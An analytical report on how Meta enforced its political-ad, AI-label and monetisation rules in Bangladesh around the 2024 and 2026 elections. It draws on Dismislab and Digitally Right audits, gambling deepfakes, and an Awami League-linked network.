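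Spending in the Ad Library is a weak measure of how much political material a page showed voters, because pages could also spread material for free. The Daily Star found that Dhaka Television, a pro-government page that called itself a news site but was not on Bangladesh's list of registered channels, had paid $800 for ads across four pages in a year. It spread most of its material without paying, by sharing the same videos across a network of pages and posting them in Facebook groups.

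### An ad that asked for likes

In October 2023, after the study year ended, a Facebook page ran an ad telling people to "like on the right" if they wanted Khaleda Zia, the BNP leader and former prime minister, to win. The ad had no disclaimer, and Meta removed it. Abrar and Raso (2025) found in *They want Dr. Yunus for five years, but only to farm ‘likes’* that the page had posted only one piece of political content that year, a video of a rickshaw-puller criticising the government.

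The wording takes advantage of Facebook's layout for such ads, which puts a "like" button at the bottom right. People who click it to show support for Khaleda Zia are in fact liking the page. A.M. Faruk, who runs a digital marketing agency in Dhaka, told Abrar and Raso that page owners want followers because people judge a page's credibility by how many it has. Whoever paid for the Khaleda Zia ad may therefore have cared very little about who won the election.

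The same tactic had been used in April 2021, when a page called Milton Samadder ran an ad with a photograph of Delwar Hossain Sayeedi, an imprisoned leader of the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, and a quote falsely attributed to him asking people to "vote on the right". Meta removed that ad too. Abrar and Raso describe a photograph and a caption, with no sign of AI, so it was not a deepfake.

Meta's rules depend on what an ad contains, so an ad that calls for a politician to win an election needs a disclaimer even if the advertiser only wants likes. In the Khaleda Zia case, Meta enforced this rule against a page with almost no political history, where its detection might be expected to fail. Abrar and Raso do not report how long the ad ran before Meta acted.

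### What Digitally Right recommended

Drawing on interviews with experts, the researchers recommended that Meta and other platforms regularly audit their keywords for Bangladesh, define social issues there more precisely, and work more closely with local groups. They also asked the Election Commission or the government to require every platform to publish data on political ads in Bangladesh, with rules on what to disclose and how. Chowdhury argued that this would help the commission and election observers monitor paid campaigning and see whether candidates or parties were spreading disinformation.

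A keyword audit would probably help the appliance sellers. If Meta gave less weight to the word "Minister", it would flag fewer fridge ads, but it might also miss more ads about actual ministers. Better keywords also wouldn't explain why Meta treated identical ads differently, since the words in them were the same. To fix that inconsistency, Meta would have to compare each new ad with those it has already classified.

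Mandatory disclosure would cover Google and TikTok as well as Meta. Putting the government in charge of it was risky in 2023, and the Election Commission was, at least in principle, a less worrying choice. Prothom Alo's editorial questioned whether a planned data protection law was meant to hold platforms accountable or to give officials access to people's personal information. It noted that the government had made 800 requests to Google in the first half of that year, 75 of them related to defamation and criticism of the government.

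A disclosure rule limited to political ads would still leave out any that platforms fail to recognise as political. Bouchaud and Liénard could estimate what share of political ads Meta missed in Europe because they had data on every ad, whatever its label. Researchers in Bangladesh would need equally complete data to do the same.

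## How did Meta respond, and had its enforcement improved by 2026?

Meta did not comment on Digitally Right's audit, according to Prothom Alo, and it does not appear to have answered the findings since. Its statements about Bangladesh have been much more general. In December 2024 Miranda Sissons, its director for human rights policy, met Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel laureate who led the interim government after Hasina's fall. According to his office's account, *The chief advisor meets Meta’s director for human rights policy in Dhaka* (2024), Sissons said Meta stayed alert to people using its platforms to spread disinformation. That does not explain why Meta accepted blank disclaimers or classified identical ads differently. The content Meta removed, labelled or left alone is better evidence of whether its enforcement improved.

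### The Tarique Rahman video

In late 2023, a Facebook video appeared to show the BNP's exiled leader, Tarique Rahman, suggesting that his party "keep quiet" about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. Parkin called this a potentially ruinous position in a Muslim-majority country with strong sympathy for Palestinians. The Tech Global Institute and Witness, a media non-profit, both concluded that the video was probably AI-generated. Meta removed it after the Financial Times asked for comment.

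AKM Wahiduzzaman, a BNP official, told Parkin that the party had asked Meta to remove such content but that "most of the time they don't bother to reply". His claim is hard to test because he didn't say how many requests the party had made, and the party had an interest in the complaint. Still, the removal shows that Meta was willing to act against an ordinary post once someone there looked at it. If that took a call from an international newspaper, few Bangladeshi candidates could expect the same response, especially just before a vote.

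Meta now relies more on labels. In July 2024, it moved the manipulated media section of its policy from the misinformation it removes to the content it labels, according to Čejková's *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*. A similar video might now stay up with a notice attached, so counting removals would be a poor way to tell whether enforcement had improved.

Sabhanaz Rashid Diya told Parkin that the platforms' solutions were "very western-centric" and that the platforms took the problem less seriously in other parts of the world. She has also criticized rules that cover only political ads. The Rahman video supports that criticism because, as far as anyone has shown, it was an ordinary post, like the four deepfakes that Dismislab exposed.

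Ad rules still matter despite her point. Prothom Alo's *BNP spends Tk 3.7m on Facebook campaigning, Jamaat Tk 1.3m* found that 112 pages spent $52,411 on political ads in the 30 days to 23 January 2026. That is about a seventh of what all political advertisers in Bangladesh spent in the full year that Digitally Right studied.

### A network linked to the Awami League

On 29 May 2024, Meta announced that it had removed 50 Facebook accounts and 98 pages in Bangladesh for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for networks of accounts that work together and mislead people about who is behind them. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes pages that posed as invented news outlets or used the names of real ones. A few used the BNP's name but posted against the party. The network praised the government and accused the BNP of corruption and of a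 role in pre-election violence. Meta linked the network to people associated with the Awami League and the Center for Research and Information, which Global Voices describes as the party's research wing.

About 3.4 million accounts followed at least one of the pages. By comparison, the Croatian network in the same report had about 100 page followers and the Israeli one about 500. Meta said it had caught many of the networks it targeted before they could build an audience, but this one already had an audience, unless a great many of its followers were fake. Voters learned about the network nearly five months after the election. The report covers the first quarter of 2024 and does not give the date Meta removed the pages, so it is unclear whether they were running on polling day.

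The network spent only about $60 on ads, so none of its pages could have been among the 355 in Digitally Right's audit, each of which had spent more than $100. Better disclaimers would not have exposed the network either. This further supports Diya's argument and is unrelated to AI.

The Awami League side rejected the findings. Mohammad Ali Arafat, then state minister for information, said in Prothom Alo's *Misleading information on Facebook, ‘affiliation’ with ruling party* that Meta had offered no specific evidence and had not explained how the people behind the pages were involved with the party. He had a point, because Franklin and colleagues name nobody in the Bangladeshi network and do not describe its links to the party, so outsiders cannot check those links. Global Voices reported that Meta had identified a coordinator at the research centre, Tonmoy Ahmed, but Meta's account of the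 network does not mention him.

The charge of bias is weaker, because Meta acted against this network for its fake accounts, regardless of what they posted. UNB cites journalists and civil society members who contrasted the $60 with the BNP's verified pages, which they said had spread disinformation and incitement without consequences. A party that posts a falsehood under its own name may break other rules, but it is not hiding its identity. To show bias, the critics would need a comparable pro-BNP network that Meta knew about and left alone, and UNB's article does not describe one.

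Franklin and colleagues also wrote that Meta had not seen the people behind such networks use photorealistic AI media of politicians "as a broader trend". Within months, scammers in Bangladesh were using such media in paid ads.

### Deepfakes that ran as ads

Dismislab searched the Ad Library for the name "Yunus" each week from 20 October to 20 November 2024. Toma, in *Deepfake videos turn political figures into gambling promoters on Facebook*, reports nine deepfake videos in more than 140 ads for gambling apps. In one, a fake Yunus promises at least 50,000 taka a month to anyone who plays for two to three hours a day. These paid deepfakes of political figures appeared ten months after the election and were meant to make money rather than win votes.

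Meta classified only one of the nine videos as political. That video included a picture of Sheikh Hasina, and Toma infers that Meta's software recognised her as a political figure but did not recognise Yunus, who was running the country at the time. The video ran 132 times on 45 pages without a disclaimer. Facebook showed it at least 40,000 times per run on average, or more than five million times in total. It can be called a deepfake political ad in the sense that Meta classified it as political, but it promoted a casino.

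Meta missed eight of the nine videos but recognised 132 of just over 140 ads. Neither figure is a reliable detection rate, because copies of the one recognised video accumulated in the archive for ten weeks, while copies of the other eight disappeared when the ads ended.

Meta did not classify the other eight videos as political, so it did not enforce its AI disclosure rule for political ads on them either.

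Meta should not have accepted these ads in any case, because it bans gambling ads aimed at Bangladesh. The ban had little visible effect. Abrar's *Gambling ads persist on Meta, now boosted by AI videos* found 4,161 gambling ads from 225 pages on 12 August 2025, using only ten search terms. The ads included 46 AI-made videos. One imitated a rally of the National Citizen Party, founded by leaders of the 2024 uprising. In it, a figure resembling the party's Hasnat Abdullah recommended a betting site as a livelihood for the poor.

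In a case from the following month, Meta only had to recognise a copy of a video that fact-checkers had debunked, with no judgement needed about AI or politics. In *Debunked video resurfaces as ads on Meta platforms*, Raso describes genuine footage with a false caption claiming that men had gang-raped a Hindu woman in Gazipur. The footage came from Rangpur, after people there had beaten two men to death on suspicion of theft. Fact Watch, one of Meta's fact-checking partners, had already flagged posts of the video as misleading, which should have kept it out of ads. A page run from India advertised it anyway from 21 September, and the ad was still active nearly three days later, when Raso wrote about it.

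### Did Meta get better at recognising political ads?

Dismislab repeated parts of the 2023 audit three times in 2025. The searches differed in ways that matter for comparing them.

| When | What the researchers looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, four days over four months | 30 keywords | 50 undetected ads; no total |
| 15–17 May 2025 | Yunus's name and "5 years" | 55 ads without disclaimers, of which Meta had removed 12 |
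| 7 September 2025 | "DUCSU", the Dhaka University student union | 231 ads: 66% with disclaimers, 9% removed, 25% undetected |
| 7–12 December 2025 | Ads naming parties or leaders | 502 ads, at least 41 of them undetected |

The May ads used the slogan "We want Dr. Yunus in power for five years", mostly to collect likes for businesses. Four of the six page administrators who spoke to Abrar and Raso said they had hired vendors to promote their pages and had not made the ads themselves. One vlog page ran three ads with the same photograph of Yunus. Meta removed two of them and left the third running.

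In the student election, Meta treated two rival candidates for general secretary inconsistently. Abrar found that Meta removed two ads by Arafat Chowdhury because they had no disclaimer, but left up five ads for Sheikh Tanvir Bari Hamim that also had none. Meta's policy covers any election, and the company had removed ads about student elections in India, Nepal and Sri Lanka.

These two checks suggest that Meta missed roughly three undeclared ads for every one it caught. In May it caught 12 out of 55, or 22 per cent. In September it removed about 21 and missed about 58, a catch rate of 27 per cent. The true rates could be lower, because undetected ads that had already ended could not be counted. The September rate could also be higher, because some advertisers may have added a disclaimer after Meta flagged their ads.

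Then, in December, Abrar found 41 undetected ads out of 502, or about 8 per cent. This result is not evidence of progress, because it cannot be validly compared with either the 25 per cent of three months earlier or the 50 ads of 2023.

The share of political ads that Meta missed in 2023 cannot be calculated, because neither Prothom Alo nor The Business Standard reports how many ads matching the same keywords Meta had classified correctly. Fifty missed ads would be 8 per cent of a total of 625, but half of a total of 100. The counts of 50 and 41 cannot be compared either, because the researchers used different search terms over a different number of days, and the BNP boycotted the 2024 election but campaigned hard in 2026.

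The 8 per cent also depends heavily on how honest advertisers were. If they had correctly declared 450 of the 502 ads, Meta would have had only 52 left to find and would have missed 41 of them, or 79 per cent. If they had declared none, Meta would have missed 8 per cent. Abrar does not say how many ads were declared, but it was probably a lot. Prothom Alo counted more than 3,000 ads for the main parties in Meta's political category in the month to 23 January. Established parties in a national election are more likely than students to have gone through authorisation, so the share of missed ads could easily fall between September and December without any improvement in Meta's software.

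Hungary offers a cleaner test of Meta's ability to detect political ads, because candidates there had no way to declare one after Meta stopped accepting them in the European Union in October 2025. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reports that 14 candidates of the ruling party, Fidesz, nevertheless placed 181 ads in January 2026. Meta classified 19 as political and missed the other 162, or 90 per cent. Abrar attributes the failures in Bangladesh to Meta's weak grasp of Bangla and local politics. That is probably part of the explanation, but the Hungarian result suggests the problem is wider.

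Abrar also counted at least 42 ads for T-shirts, hoodies, books and other goods with party names or logos, none of which Meta had classified as political. It is unclear whether the 502 included these ads. Adding them to the 41 would roughly double the share that Meta missed, though a hoodie seller who doesn't name a funder harms voters much less than a candidate who doesn't. Meta was also inconsistent with these ads, removing one for BNP hoodies but not a similar one, from another page, for hoodies of the party's youth wing.

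Meta's inconsistent treatment of identical ads is the best available evidence on whether its enforcement improved, because researchers can detect it without knowing the total number of ads. Digitally Right found this inconsistency in 2023, and Dismislab found much the same in May, September and December 2025, so there is no sign of progress on this point.

### Labels on AI-made videos

Meta made progress on ordinary posts. It had no AI label for them when Bangladesh voted in January 2024. That May, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2024* (2024), it began adding a "Made with AI" label when it detected standard technical markers in a file or when users disclosed using AI.

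Just before the next election, Dismislab checked how often AI-made videos were labelled. For *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Islam and Abrar collected everything published from 1 to 15 January 2026 by 21 Facebook pages and profiles that regularly posted AI-made videos. Of the 576 AI-made videos on Facebook, 60 per cent had no label, compared with 94 per cent of 181 videos on YouTube channels belonging to seven of the pages and all 50 videos on two TikTok accounts. Facebook had the highest share of labelled videos, although the TikTok sample was very small.

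Some viewers of the labelled videos saw no warning, because the label appeared in the main Facebook app but not on the website or in Facebook Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app. Islam and Abrar do not say how many people watched each way, so the share of viewers who saw a warning is unknown.

Most of the videos they describe showed invented people, so they were not deepfakes. These characters included a shopkeeper who complained that BNP men ate at his stall without paying and a policewoman who praised Jamaat-e-Islami. Other videos imitated real people, including Tarique Rahman's daughter Zaima. Comments under two of the videos suggest that some viewers thought the characters were real. One commenter thanked the "uncle" in a pro-BNP clip.

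Because Dismislab chose pages that were already posting AI videos, the 60 per cent applies to heavy users of AI and may not hold for AI content on Facebook generally. Still, the volume had clearly grown. The Daily Star's *AI dominates pre-election campaigns in Bangladesh* describes an earlier count in which Dismislab reviewed 70 such videos from 11 days in June 2025, compared with more than 800 across three platforms in 15 days of January 2026. Fact-checkers also found more cases. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) counts 72 cases of AI-manipulated content between December 2025 and February 2026, 47 of them aimed at the BNP. The 2024 study of fact-checks had found three deepfakes, but the new count is broader and includes AI-edited news cards with invented quotations.

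Labels that rely on file markers or users' disclosure will miss AI content when people remove the markers and don't disclose it. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, overturned the company's decision to leave up a post without a "High Risk AI" label. It also told Meta to invest in stronger detection and write separate rules for AI-generated content. In June 2026, four months after Bangladesh's February election, Meta (2026) introduced automatic detection of AI-made ads. This may help with ads like the gambling deepfakes, but not with ordinary posts.

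### Meta and the 2026 election

Before the 2024 vote, the Election Commission asked Meta to remove disinformation. Tanvir Hasan Zoha, a cyber security analyst, told BenarNews (*Bangladesh polls body asks Facebook's parent to remove 'disinformation' in election run-up*) that the company had no office in Bangladesh, only some staff assigned to the country. Contact seems to have been closer in 2026. BSS's *Bangladesh engages Meta to counter election-time disinformation* (2026) reports that Lutfey Siddiqi, the interim government's envoy, met with Meta in Davos that January. Siddiqi said the company was keen to communicate in real time during the election, according to UNB's *Meta to coordinate to curb election misinformation*.

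The European Union Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) found that social media platforms were slow to respond to reports from within the country and "appeared ill-prepared" to protect the quality of information at scale. The mission identified at least 23 pieces of viral disinformation that each reached a million views within 24 hours, and recommended that Bangladesh place binding legal duties on platforms. These findings are valuable because the observers are independent of Digitally Right, which is responsible for almost all the other checks. However, the mission's summary does not separate Meta from TikTok or give response times for either.

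Amnesty International wrote to Meta on 10 February, two days before the vote, to ask how it would keep Facebook from putting human rights at risk. Meta replied that it could not answer within the two weeks Amnesty had allowed. Because the letter came so late, Meta's failure to answer is weak evidence about its preparations. Dismislab's articles on political ads do not mention asking Meta for comment, so Meta may have been silent on those findings because it was not asked about them.

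A separate Meta rule bars candidates, elected officials and government bodies from earning money through its platforms. In *Meta bars elected officials from earning, but 13 Bangladeshi MPs can monetize*, Das found 13 members of the new parliament whose verified accounts were enrolled to do so. Dismislab asked Meta for comment but had received no reply when it published the article. Meta had suspended earnings for one candidate, Meghna Alam, on 28 January 2026 and restored them three days after that year's election. It did not suspend earnings for another candidate, Tasneem Jara, whose account had 7.6 million followers.

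These accounts earn money from Facebook, whereas political advertisers pay it, so the findings do not measure how well Meta detects political ads. But they make it harder to blame all of Meta's enforcement failures on the difficulty of moderating Bangla. One of the 13 pages listed its owner as a politician and named Jamaat-e-Islami as the organisation responsible for it, and the party had paid for political ads there, so Meta already had the information it needed to apply its rule. By October 2026, Dismislab had found another 19 enrolled pages belonging to the police, the navy and other security agencies, according to bdnews24.com's *Dismislab finds government agencies earning on Facebook despite Meta’s monetisation policy* (2026). The most recent to enrol, a district police page, had joined on 22 August.
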